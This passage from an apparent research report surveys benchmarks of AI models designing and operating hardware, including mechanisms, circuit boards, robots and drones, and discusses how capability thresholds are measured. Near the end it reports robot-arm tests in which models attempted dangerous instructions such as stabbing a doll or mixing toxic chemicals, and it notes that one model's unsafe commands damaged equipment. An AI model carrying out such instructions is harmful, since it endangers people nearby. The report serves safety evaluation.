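Each request describes what the mechanism has to do but leaves the design open, so the same test may have to be carried out differently on different designs. For example, a tester has to raise the weight of a weight-driven clock but wind up a spring-driven one. A separate AI agent therefore adapts a fixed set of tests to each design, and a program runs them. The mechanism passes if it does everything in the request and its parts don't cut through each other.

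Each model had one attempt per mechanism, with up to three hours of working time. Fable 5.1 produced 32 working designs, GPT-6 Astra 22, Grok 4.6 19 and Kimi K3 14. Fable solved 27 of the 31 tasks of low or medium complexity, but only 5 of the 15 most complex. All four models did worst on mechanisms whose parts have to engage, slide, lock or release. None of them got credit for a music box or a hinged toolbox, even though the researchers rate the toolbox as undemanding in every respect.

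A model's CAD score seems to predict these results poorly. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 57% on Parametric CAD Bench, but Fable designed ten more working mechanisms than Astra. This compares only two models, and Fable ran in different agent software on the two benchmarks, which may explain some of the difference.

The agents' success depended heavily on the tests they could run while designing. Zhang and colleagues varied this support for two of the models.

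| What the agent had while designing | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements only | 1 of 46 | 3 of 46 |
| A simulator as well | 8 | 10 |
| Full tests of every function, with pass or fail as the only feedback | 0 | 8 |
| Full tests with detailed feedback | 22 | 19 |

Astra scored zero partly because it handed in some work unfinished. Even so, a developer that gave Astra only the requirements would have concluded that it could hardly design mechanisms. Repeated attempts also helped. Grok solved 36 tasks when it had up to eight tries at each and a record of its earlier tries.

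With only a simulator, the agents often tested the wrong things. Astra ran its alarm clock's escapement, the part that keeps time, for ten simulated minutes and tested the striker separately. It never set the alarm and let it go off, and a gear wheel in the finished clock cut through the alarm lever.

The full tests caught subtler mistakes. Fable designed a gripper that held a block well the first time, but the block tipped over when released, and the jaws then closed without catching it. The gripper passed after Fable widened the pads and the support under the block and lowered the limit on the input force.

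All of these results come from a simplified simulation. To save time, it can treat two gears as a simple coupling and ignore the contact between their teeth. Zhang and colleagues also 3D-printed a few of the mechanisms, including a two-digit counter and a gravity timer, but only as examples, so they did not measure how often the designs work when built.

### Circuits and circuit boards

In electronics, a single wrong connection can destroy a board. *HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026) contains 300 circuit projects from open-source sites and 2,914 component datasheets. The model received a description of each circuit and the relevant datasheets. It divided the circuit into modules, chose components, wired each module and joined the modules into a complete schematic, a list of which pins connect to each other. Software then checked the wiring against fixed rules and simulated the circuit to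 see whether voltages and currents stayed within safe limits.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with average pass rates of 78% on the wiring rules and 68% in simulation. Only 8% of its designs were correct throughout, which is consistent with those averages because a single error makes a design incorrect. If a board had to pass ten independent checks and a model passed each one 78% of the time, about 8% of its boards would pass them all (0.78¹⁰).

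The models were very accurate with pins that have a familiar name and one function, such as a clock or reset pin. They made more mistakes with chips that need several ground connections and with pins that can serve several functions, sometimes assigning the same pin two incompatible ones.

All six models in the study are now well behind the best current models. They also could not repair a circuit after simulating it, and the results for mechanisms suggest this is a severe handicap. The 8% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a current model could do with a simulator and several attempts.

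The layout comes after the schematic and includes the copper tracks that join the components on the board. In *PCBWorld*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave models boards with the components already in place and asked them to draw the tracks. A board passed if every connection was complete and KiCad, an open-source design program, found no design-rule violations. Each language model had five attempts at each board, and the best one counted.

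| Method | Simple artificial boards | Small real boards | Ten medium real boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 65% | 0% |
| Freerouting, a conventional program | 100% | 80% | 78% |
| A small network trained on artificial boards | 100% | 86% | 45% |

GPT-5.4 achieved these results by drawing one track at a time and looking at the updated board. When it had to plan every move in advance, its success rate on small real boards fell from 65% to 19%. When it wrote the board file directly, the rate was 2%.

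GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model either. Its weakness at drawing tracks might matter little for a threshold, because an agent that can run software could use Freerouting to draw them. A developer who tested the model without such tools would be imposing a restriction that few real users would accept.

### Robots for a real obstacle course

In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, GPT-5.5 chose components for a small quadcopter and a line-following robot directly from catalogues. The researchers could not verify any of its 30 designs as feasible under their final engineering models, which contained 34 constraints for the quadcopter and 61 for the line follower. But the set of designs that counted as feasible changed substantially as they revised those models, and some of the values, such as friction, may have to be measured. A design may therefore fail these checks because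 it is bad or because the model uses a wrong value.

Nehme and colleagues built the robots, so they could tell the difference, at least for designs that passed. Their agents designed robots to cross ten obstacles: a ramp, a wall, steps, a gap, a gap with a drop, a narrow bridge, a rope, round bumps, a seesaw and a U-turn on a tilted plate. Each obstacle had three levels of difficulty, and the harder levels were larger or steeper and allowed less time. The parts in stock included ten motors but were mostly building-brick pieces such as beams, gears, wheels, chains and pins. The four coding agents used Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

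For each obstacle, an agent had 30 simulations to find a robot that could cross it and then stay upright for five seconds. The robot had to do this from three slightly different starts, one a millimetre off centre and another 50 milliseconds late. If the agent failed, it got 30 more simulations and could design a part for 3D printing.

Counting both rounds, the agents passed 98% of the tasks at the easiest level, 70% at the middle level and 48% at the hardest. Inventive designs included wheel-legs, printed hoops and trolleys that hung from the rope. Two conventional search methods, random search and a genetic algorithm, passed none of the tasks with 30 simulations per task.

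The agents' success seems to come from both engineering knowledge and practice. Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, passed with its first basic idea in 57% of its runs, and trying more ideas did not predict success. But when the models had to give a design in a single reply, without a simulator, none passed more than 2 of the 30 tasks.

Meeting several requirements at once was much harder. Each agent also designed one robot for all ten obstacles at the easiest level, and no robot crossed more than six. The requirements conflict, since the robot needs high clearance for the bumps, a narrow body for the bridge, and a light body that can hang for the rope. Three of the agents reached seven in simulation when specialist agents worked on separate obstacles and another agent combined their designs, though the researchers ran each version only once. Most commercial products also have to satisfy conflicting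 requirements, so a high score on single obstacles probably overstates how close the agents are to designing products.

### From the simulator to the course

The researchers first set up their simulator with public data about the parts. Fifteen early designs passed in simulation, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart, gears came out of mesh and loads shifted.

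Opus 5.5 then improved the simulator. It asked people to carry out bench tests, such as tilting a course board until a car slid and hanging bricks from a joint until it gave way. One kind of pin resisted turning with only 4.5 newton-millimetres of torque, compared with the 24.5 used in the simulator. Opus 5.5 also compared videos of real runs with their simulations and added missing effects, such as chains that skip and battery power that sags under load. It kept a change only if the simulator then matched both the videos used to improve it and others set aside for checking. The new simulator correctly predicted 35 of 38 real runs, including 9 of the 10 set aside.

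With this simulator, 86 of the agents' 120 attempts at single obstacles produced a robot that passed. The researchers built all 86, gave each up to three tries on the real course, and counted a robot as successful if it crossed once.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Passed in simulation | 39 | 28 | 19 |
| Crossed the real course | 30 | 19 | 8 |
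| Share of simulated passes that held | 77% | 68% | 42% |
| Share of all tasks that ended in a real crossing | 75% | 48% | 20% |

The early designs were different robots, so the rise from none to 66% overall does not reliably measure how much the simulator improved. The 42% figure for level 3 is also uncertain because it is based on 19 robots, which gives a rough 95% interval of 20% to 64%.

At the two easier levels, 73% of the robots that passed in simulation held up in testing, and 18 failed. The agents redesigned those 18 once, using videos of the failures, and all but five then passed, which raised the share to 93%. When a robot had got partway across before failing, the agents usually replaced the whole mechanism, and all seven of those replacements crossed. Because the agents had just watched the robots fail on the same course, the 93% measures how well they recover from a failure,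 not how well their next designs would do on a new course.

### What this means for a threshold measured on computers

The sim-to-real gap, the share of simulated passes that failed on the real course, was 0.23 at level 1, 0.32 at level 2 and 0.58 at level 3. This is a problem for a threshold measured only in simulation, because a developer would probably set it at difficult tasks, where simulation was least reliable. If the threshold were success on 40% of the level 3 tasks, the agents' combined score would cross it in simulation, at 48%, but not on the real course, at 20%.

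The developer can't correct for this by multiplying its simulated scores by 0.66. The share that holds depends on the difficulty of the task and the quality of the simulator, and with the first simulator it was zero. It may also depend on how long the agent searches. If a simulator wrongly passes one bad design in twenty, an agent that tries 30 independent bad designs has about a 79% chance of finding one that passes (1 − 0.95³⁰). Real attempts are far from independent, since the agents mostly adjusted the same machine, but a longer search still gives them more chances to benefit from the simulator's mistakes.

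Simulation could also mislead a developer about which model is the better designer. Opus 5.5 passed the most tasks in simulation, 24 of 30, but GPT-6 Astra's robots made the most real crossings, 17 to Opus's 15. With one run per task, a difference this small could easily be luck.

Some simulators will be too strict and reject designs that would work. The sim-to-real gap misses this error because the researchers mostly didn't build designs that had failed in simulation, some of which might have worked. Two of the robots designed for all ten obstacles crossed six in reality but only five in simulation. This weakens the argument that computer tests of design are safe to use because they trigger safeguards too early, since a simulator that rejected too many good designs would trigger them too late.

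How much simulation overstates ability also depends on who is using the model. Across the two easier levels, 67 of 80 tasks (84%) ended in a simulated pass. Only 49 (61%) ended in a real crossing at first, but 62 (78%) did after the round of redesign. The simulated score was much too high for someone who builds the first design and gives up when it fails, but nearly right for a group that could film the failure and try again. A developer worried about capable groups should therefore be slow to discount a high score in simulation.

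People spent an estimated 240 hours assembling, repairing and testing the robots for the agents, and small assembly errors caused some of the failures. Most of the parts were ready-made and snapped together, so the builders avoided much of the trouble that Keil expects with custom parts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that current agents can design small machines from known parts, but much weaker evidence about machines that need new parts.

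Some of the 29 robots that failed on their first visit to the real course may have had a sound design but a poor controller. Their motor programs were fixed, whereas a robot that could detect a slipping wheel might have recovered.

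## How well AI systems operate hardware they are given

Operating a machine well means noticing a slip or a stumble and correcting it while the machine moves. Tests of how well AI models do this produced very different results in the second half of 2026. On robot arms alone, success rates ranged from zero to 100%, partly because newer models are better and partly because testers connected the models to the arms in different ways.

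### A robot dog and a beach ball

In the first phase of Anthropic's Project Fetch, in August 2025, two teams, one with Claude and one without it, began by driving a robot dog with a handheld controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the dog's camera and lidar, a laser sensor that maps the surroundings, and write a program to steer it. The last task was to write a program that would make the dog find and fetch a ball on its own. Anthropic reported that the team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the team without it finished six.

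Claude helped most with connecting to the robot dog. There are several ways to do this, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed some of the wrong advice, gave up on the easiest method and needed a hint from the organisers. Once connected, that team was quicker to write a steering program, but the program from the team with Claude was easier to use because it streamed live video. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball by itself.

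In the second phase, which Anthropic published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone. Over three trials, it took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete all four tasks that both teams had finished, about 38 times as fast as the unaided team and 19 times as fast as the aided one. It took 12 minutes 7 seconds to complete all five programming tasks that the aided team had finished, compared with the team's 264 minutes, and wrote about a tenth as much code.

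Opus 4.7 did much worse with the ball. It got the dog behind the ball and into position to push it back, but it pushed clumsily and the ball didn't come back. People with a handheld controller could return it after some practice, because they saw the ball veer off and adjusted the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, and Anthropic thinks current models very likely could too, given more time and better supporting software.

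The 38-fold speed-up is better evidence of skill at programming than of skill at operating hardware, because the robot dog's built-in software handled the walking and none of the tasks involved controlling its legs directly. Opus 4.7 failed at the one task that depended on fine corrections to a moving object.

### One robot, several ways to control it

The dog's software gave Opus 4.7 a convenient control interface, but other interfaces are much harder to use. In July 2026, Berman and colleagues tested twelve language models on simulated robots through interfaces ranging from motor commands to a ready-made robot policy.

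| What the model did | Typical results |
|---|---|
| Commanded the motors or the hand directly | Completed 0% to 5.5% of arm tasks; one model kept a robot dog balanced but couldn't make it stand up |
| Wrote a program to control the motors | Several models balanced the dog for nearly two seconds; none got a humanoid to stand up |
| Trained a controller by trial and error | The better models got the dog to stand; none got the humanoid up |
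| Gave speeds and directions to a walking policy | The best model scored 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks with the dog |

The arm tasks were simple kitchen jobs, such as putting a plate on the stove. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts, and many models never succeeded. But the newer models usually got further before failing and were better at reaching and grasping the right object.

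Some failures came from imprecise estimates of where objects were. The researchers gave the models a cursor they could move over the gripper camera's image to read the distance to any point. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps, which contain similar information spread over the whole image, made little difference. A developer who tested Mythos Preview without the cursor would have missed most of what it could do on these tasks, and a customer could easily add one.

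A ready-made control policy for the arm helped even more, but the language models often interfered with it. In these tests, the policy proposed each movement and the language model could accept, change or replace it. On familiar tasks, every language model did worse with the policy than the policy did alone, because it overrode good proposals. A language model seems to add most when the policy cannot do the task itself. On three new tasks that the policy could not complete at all, some of the stronger models succeeded in some of their attempts.

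The researchers also ran fewer, less formal trials with a real robot dog. No model could walk it once around the office corridors, whatever help the researchers gave. Some models missed a turn, and others treated a turn as complete when the robot hadn't turned. One detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it.

### Why the researchers paused the simulator

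Berman and colleagues paused their simulation of a legged robot while the model controlling it chose each command. Balancing takes about 83 commands a second, and without extended reasoning the models produced only 0.2 to 0.4 a second. In an unpaused simulation, the robot would have needed 200 to 400 commands in the time a model took to send one, and it would have fallen. Every model would have failed, so the test could not have shown which models had some grasp of balance and which had none.

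A score from a paused simulation is an upper limit, because a real robot can't be paused while the model works out its answer. The score estimates what the model could do if it answered a few hundred times faster, so it is useful as an early warning but overstates the present danger. Speed isn't the only obstacle, since the models failed to get the humanoid up even when they had all the time they needed.

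A model can also compensate for being slow by writing a program that runs at full speed without the model, or by instructing a control policy that makes the fast corrections.

The researchers did not pause the simulator for the arm. An arm bolted to a table stays still while a model computes its next action, so its operator has some of a designer's freedom to examine a failure and try something else. If AI systems are worse at operating hardware than at designing it mainly because operators have less time, the gap should be small for fixed arms and large for balancing robots and tasks with moving targets. Results since July fit this pattern reasonably well.

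### How quickly arm control has improved

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra's control of two simulated arms in RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tasks. Astra used camera images to choose where each hand should go next, and ordinary software worked out the joint movements. Astra completed 22% of 2,100 attempts. GPT-5.5, an older model from the same company, completed 0.9% with the same controls.

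The researchers also tried Astra on real arms but stopped early because it repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged the equipment. Nobody was hurt. It seemed to the researchers that Astra understood the tasks better than it could carry them out safely.

*Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reduces this problem. Before the robot moves, "guards" check each command, trim any that exceed the machine's limits, and restrict how far an arm can travel in one step. The framework also makes real-world tests much less laborious. Setting up a small benchmark and running a first model took under two days, and each further model took three to eight hours. At least for table-top arms, this weakens the argument that developers should track design ability because operating ability is too slow to test on real machines. On four manipulation tasks, Astra outscored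 GPT-5.6 Sol by 33 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5 outscored Opus 5 by 24.

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger comparison by many of the same researchers, tested nine language models on a real two-armed robot. The six tasks included stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. Each model had 20 tries at each task, with up to 40 actions per try, and earned partial credit for each stage it reached. Gemini 4 Argon had the best average score, 48.4%, just ahead of Opus 5.5. Few tries completed the whole task.

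The models seldom got stuck on what to do next. Most attempts ended because the model ran out of actions or made a mistake it could not undo, such as squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. When the task was to stack bowls, the walls were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it held a bowl or had closed on nothing. The stronger models saved actions by lifting to check, while the weaker ones often let go of bowls they had already grasped and tried again. All five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of their attempts, and none of the four weaker ones did so in more than 25%.

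Leet and colleagues estimate that the best score doubled every 54 days between July and October, with a 95% interval of 36 to 60 days. This trend can't last on the same test, because one more doubling would take the score to 97%. The estimate is also based on only four months of data and a few record-setting models, and GPT-6 Astra graded all the videos, including those of its own attempts. Still, the whole interval implies fast progress, and Zhang and colleagues' test shows an even larger jump between two models.

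Astra did far better when it could write programs during the task. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, ran it as a coding agent connected to a real arm, with a camera that measures distance and up to two hours per attempt. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups, which included assembling parts, building towers from a picture and turning six dice to a given number. It succeeded in nine of ten attempts at throwing objects at a target. Throwing requires a quick, well-timed release, which a program can handle once the model has worked out the timing.

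These three tests gave the same model very different results.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | What it could use | Limit per attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, simulated arms | Camera images, direct hand movements | 100 replies | 22% of attempts completed |
| Leet and colleagues, real arms | Camera images, direct hand movements | 40 actions | 42.5% average, with partial credit |
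| Jia and colleagues, real arms | Camera images, distances, its own programs | 2 hours | At least 80% completed in seven of eight set-ups |

The tasks differed too, so the table doesn't show how much each condition mattered. But accurate distances and the chance to write code both helped models in Berman and colleagues' tests, and both probably helped Astra. Whether a model crossed a threshold written as "completes 50% of manipulation tasks" would depend on which of these tests the developer chose.

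### The price of a slow operator

In Jia and colleagues' tests, turning six dice took Astra 38 minutes on average and cost $21 in model use. Folding a towel took 51 minutes when the arms moved in sequence. A later version grouped several movements into one request and reused earlier measurements, which cut the dice task to 17 minutes and $7.50.

Speed and cost have also improved quickly elsewhere. Leet and colleagues found that the fastest model in July completed 12 stages of a task per hour, and the fastest in September completed 54. The lowest cost per stage fell from $2.36 to $0.38. But no model was both the fastest and the cheapest. Astra on its fastest service cost $4.51 per stage, while the cheapest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, took about four minutes per stage. Gemini 4 Argon sometimes paused for so long while reasoning that an arm overheated from holding itself up.

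At 54 stages an hour and $4.51 a stage, Astra costs about $245 an hour per robot. Gemini 3.8 Flash costs about $5.50 an hour but does roughly a quarter as much work. Running two hundred robots would therefore cost about $49,000 an hour with Astra and $1,100 with Gemini. For now, cost and speed, as well as ability, limit the danger that one person could direct a great many robots through a language model, but neither model's cost would be likely to deter someone who needs only one robot for an hour.

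Cost is also an obstacle for employers. Anthropic has built an index of how well robots can do the tasks in American jobs. According to a summary published with Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, today's robots can manage about 75% of physical tasks, though usually only under restricted conditions, and their cost is competitive with human labour for just 0.3%.

### Models trained only for robots

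Companies also train dedicated robot policies, which act many times a second and don't need a language model to choose each movement. RoboDojo's public leaderboard lists 40 such policies, and in September Astra's average was higher than any of theirs. The best of the 40, DM0.5, completed 19.3% of attempts, far below the 80% to 90% that the Physical AI Safety Institute reports for tasks in controlled benchmarks.

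The averages hide opposite strengths.

| Kind of task in RoboDojo | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Coping with varied scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Remembering earlier events | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra leads because the benchmark includes open-ended instructions. Without them, DM0.5 would average 23.7% and Astra 20.4%. The contrast is sharper on single tasks. Astra arranged objects to form the largest number in 60% of attempts, while no dedicated policy reached 5%. The best policy built a tower in 79% of attempts and Astra in 2%. One of Astra's failures came from knocking over the blocks it had already stacked. The comparison slightly favours Astra because it, unlike the policies, received a written description of each task and its scoring.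 But because Astra and the policies succeed at such different tasks, any single figure for "ability to operate robot arms" mostly reflects how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains.

The two kinds of model can also work together. Hierarchical systems have long used a language model to plan and a policy to move the robot. *Next-Manip* (2026) adds a small classifier that decides at each point whether the policy or a reasoning agent should control the robot, so the slow, expensive agent takes over only when the policy needs help. If such combinations have the strengths of both, separate tests of a language model and a policy will understate what a customer can do with the pair.

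Dedicated models can now handle long jobs in staged settings. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, the Chinese company Galbot won the household, restaurant and supermarket events with autonomous robots. The household event took around half an hour and included tidying, laundry and an unannounced parcel at the door. *全自主参赛拿下三项金牌，具身智能从赛场测试迈向真实场景应用* (张, 2026) reads like publicity for the winner, but it reports that teams could steer their robots by remote control for half the points, and that most did. This suggests the events were hard, because a team that cared only about its expected score would accept that penalty only if it thought its robot would do less than half as well on its own.

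Language models are starting to be tested on humanoids in a similar way. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of ten household and industrial tasks in which models control a simulated Unitree G1. In July, no model could get this robot to stand up. Each model practises every task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then works in ten new scenes. Allowing practice makes the test closer to how a customer would use a model, and the scores also reflect how well the model learns the robot's quirks.

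### Five skills and one flight

Operating hardware often takes several skills at once, and being good at most of them may not be enough. Andon Labs, which evaluates AI models, tested whether models could fly a small drone through an office to find and follow a person. Search-and-rescue teams could use this ability, as could someone carrying out unlawful surveillance. The company split the job into five parts: building a map from video, locating the drone on it, flying between rooms, recognising the person, and following them. Engineers working with coding agents wrote a solution for each part as the standard.

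Anthropic and Andon Labs report that Claude Fable 5, the best of 15 models, met the standard on four of the five parts in at least one of ten simulated runs. Its average run met the standard on only three. Fable 5 did worst at building the map, where even the best result was less than half as good as the engineers' solution. On the real drone, the model recognised and followed a person better than the standard solution did, but it could not get from one room to another. Because its map was wrong, it flew the drone at a wall it mistook for a doorway.

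A developer who tested only the complete flight would have recorded a failure and might have concluded that the ability was far from being developed. The separate scores show a single large gap, and a model that closed it could go from failure to success in one generation. They also show a delay of about six months in these tests between doing something once and doing it reliably. The trial used one office and a slow drone, so it provides little evidence about flying outdoors or in a crowd.

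### Plants and factory lines

An operation threshold would have to cover more than robots. Running a water plant or a factory line requires no grasping or balance, and often little vision. The operator reads a few dozen numbers, changes a few settings and waits to see the effect. A model that can't put a plate on a stove might do this well, so poor scores on robots don't show that a model would run a plant poorly.

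Berman and colleagues' simplest tasks come a little closer to testing how well models operate hardware they are given. Models had to balance a pendulum, make a one-legged machine hop at a set speed, and keep a ball in the air with pinball flippers. They could do these tasks almost entirely from numerical readings. Newer models did clearly better, especially when they wrote a program to control the machine. But on the pendulum and pinball tasks, old and new models mostly did about equally well on their first attempts, and the newer ones then improved more by learning from their failures.

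A model can fail repeatedly at balancing a simulated pendulum without doing harm, but repeated failures at a water plant could disrupt a town's supply. With an accurate simulator of the plant, the model could make its mistakes there, but if it were connected directly to the pumps, it would make them on the real system. A useful test would therefore record first attempts separately from later ones and use faults the model had not practised on.

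Security tests on simulated industrial networks are no substitute for such a test, because they measure whether a model can break in.

### Ability and willingness

A model that fails to complete a harmful task may have refused or may have been unable to do it. RoboHarm, a benchmark that the evaluation group Robocurve published in September 2026, shows why testers have to separate the two. Three models each controlled a pair of real robot arms for 100 trials. The five instructions were all dangerous, such as stabbing a baby doll, putting a pressurised can on a stove, or mixing two household chemicals that together give off a toxic gas. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in the 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. The testers used no jailbreaks, according to *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of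 the time* (Downing, 2026).

爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), a Chinese press report, gives results for each model. GPT-6 Astra refused in 2% of trials, attempted the task in 97% and succeeded in about three-fifths of those attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20% of the time and completed 34%. MolmoAct2, a dedicated robot policy, never refused but completed only 6%.

MolmoAct2 would rank as by far the safest of the three systems if only completed harm were counted, because it was the least able. A more capable version that still didn't refuse would be the most dangerous. Fable's figures reflect both inability and refusal. It refused 20 times, the number of trials for one task, so it evidently refused that task every time and never refused the other four. Because it refused, we can't tell whether it could have done that task.

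A model that carries out a harmful instruction may have failed to recognise the danger, which is a failure of perception or judgment rather than a choice to do harm. Several instructions described the objects only vaguely, calling a lithium battery a "black brick" and the doll "the thing that's not the bread". Someone standing next to the stove is in the same danger either way, but the developer would need a different remedy for a model that missed the danger than for one that recognised it and went ahead.

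*Inspect Robots* repeated four of the five tasks in October with six language models. Four of the models, including Astra and Fable, refused to stab the doll in most trials. No model refused any of the other tasks more than 5% of the time, although those tasks could start a fire with people in the room. The models seem far more likely to refuse violence against something shaped like a person than to refuse tasks whose hazards an engineer would consider at least as serious.

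In September, Astra attempted to stab the doll in 19 of 20 trials and succeeded in 17. In October, it mostly refused what appears to be the same instruction on the same type of robot. OpenAI may have changed the model, or the testers may have changed the settings or the instructions about how to stop; Leet and colleagues do not discuss the difference. Astra's ability to move a knife with a robot arm presumably did not fall in those few weeks, so a developer who measured operating ability with harmful instructions could have recorded a sharp drop when only the refusal rate had changed. Harmless tasks that need the same movements, such as slicing bread, would avoid this problem because a model has no reason to refuse them.

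## Whether the two abilities rise together and can be told apart

If models that design hardware well always operate it well too, a developer could run only the cheaper test, which is probably the one for design. If some models are good at only one, a single test would miss those that are good only at the other. To find out, researchers have to score the same models on both kinds of task, ideally inside the same agent software. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Embodied First Exam* that changing this software can move a model's success rate by up to 12 percentage points. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), many robot benchmarks don't make clear whether they test the model or the whole system around it.

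### The same models on both kinds of task

Most studies have measured only one of the two abilities. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing the necessary data. It tested 11 models on 51 simulated robotics tasks. To test operation, it had models open a fridge, solve a small Rubik's cube with two robot arms, and write tools that another agent then used in a kitchen.

The models had only two design tasks. One was to design a wheeled base that could carry any of three robot arms up to a shelf. The other was to add springs and counterweights to small "leader" arms, which a person moves by hand to steer a robot, so that each arm would stay where the person left it. The models also trained robot policies and interpreted sensor data. Scores run from 0 to 100, and those for operation and policy training are averages.

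| Model | Operating robots | Designing the base | Balancing the arms | Training policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82 | 61 | 54 | 71 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 56 | 49 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51 | 52 | 56 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 55 | 47 | 58 |
| Grok 4.6 | 25 | 40 | 29 | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22 | 39 | 46 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 17 | 38 | 43 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 15 | 52 | 45 |
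| GLM-5.3 Flash | 8 | 37 | 33 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | 15 | 48 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7 | 44 | 16 | 20 |

The average of each model's two design scores correlates with its operation score at 0.94, where 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. With eleven models, the rough 95% interval is 0.78 to 0.98, and it should be wider because several of the models come from the same developer.

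General ability probably explains much of the correlation between design and operation. Operation correlates just as strongly, at 0.95, with the sensor tasks. Controlling for each model's average score on the sensor and policy tasks cuts the correlation between design and operation to about 0.5, which is not distinguishable from zero with only eleven models.

Larger studies of other tasks had similar results. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, compared 51 models on 12 benchmarks of the perception and reasoning a robot needs. They attribute roughly half of what the benchmarks share to general capability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 language models on ten standard benchmarks. Neither study covered designing hardware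 or operating a real machine.

"Design" may not be a single ability either. Scores on Ma and colleagues' two design tasks hardly correlate (0.07). The correlation rises to 0.60 without Opus 4.8 and Terra, whose scores were capped at 15 because their bases failed a basic check. All eleven bases scored zero for static stability with at least one of the three arms, a shared weakness that the models' averages don't show.

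Among general-purpose models, both abilities will probably keep rising, but not necessarily at the same pace. Claude Opus 4.8, from May, came third of the 11 at balancing the arms but scored only 10 on operation. Opus 5, from July, scored 4 points higher at balancing the arms and 41 points higher on operation. A developer who tracked only the arm-balancing task would have seen almost no change between the two models.

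Results from separate studies show similar mismatches between design and operation. In the mechanism tests by Zhang and colleagues, Grok 4.6 nearly matched GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.1 clearly beat Astra. In the operation tests by Ma and colleagues, Astra scored more than three times as high as Grok and also beat Fable.

Dedicated robot policies can operate hardware without having any ability to design it. DM0.5 came close to Astra's average on simulated arms, but it outputs only movements and can't write a parts list. It would score zero on a design test, so a company that trains such policies has to test operation directly.

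For general-purpose models, a broad set of design tasks might still work as a screen for operating ability. Every model in the table that averaged below 45 on design scored 25 or less on operation. But this cut-off is based on the same eleven models, so a developer would have to check it on new ones before skipping any operation tests.

### Whether writing a controller is design or operation

Some of the correlation may come from programming, which helps with both kinds of task. The model's own software determined 15% of the score for the wheeled base and affected about 60% of the score for the arms. So it matters whether writing a controller or training a robot policy counts as designing or operating.

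One can argue that writing a program to control a machine counts as designing, because it produces a file before the machine does the job. The model can test the file in simulation and try again, and other people can copy the file and run it without the model. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that sets up and runs chemistry laboratories. The system was too slow to reason about each movement during chemical work, so once it had found a sequence that worked, it wrote a script with sensor checks and recovery steps. The script ran without the model unless something unexpected happened.

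Astra solved 77% of 391 tasks when Wang and colleagues gave it complete information about a simulated world and unlimited restarts. It solved 30% of the same tasks when it had only the robot's sensors and, on most tasks, no restarts. Restarts helped it more than exact information about the objects did. A model that can develop a good controller in a simulator may therefore be much less able to get an unfamiliar job right the first time.

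On the other hand, a controller's purpose is to make a machine do something. A customer who wants a drone to inspect a roof doesn't care whether the model steers it, writes a program for it or trains a policy. Wang and colleagues built their exam on this view. Agents can choose any of the three methods, and the grader checks only whether the robot succeeded. In one soccer task, agents trained policies when they had a graphics processor and a training library, and only trained policies won. No agent would have won if the test had allowed only direct control.

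Whether training a policy counts as operation can change whether a model crosses a risk threshold. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 22 on operation but 61 on training policies, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored twice as high on operation. With an operation threshold of 60, DeepSeek would cross it if training a policy counted as operation and would otherwise be far below it.

If either ability is enough to cross the threshold, it matters little whether control software counts as design or operation, as long as one of the tests includes it. Both tests could leave it out if the design test covers only parts and drawings and the operation test allows only direct control. If the threshold requires both abilities, the classification could decide the outcome. A model that designs robots and trains control policies for them, but can't steer one itself, would cross the threshold only if those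 policies counted as operation.

It seems better to count control software as operation, since it gives a new ability to a machine that anyone can buy. But the safeguards for design should apply to it, because a developer can't take back a controller or a drawing once someone has downloaded it.

### Why researchers develop bodies and controllers together

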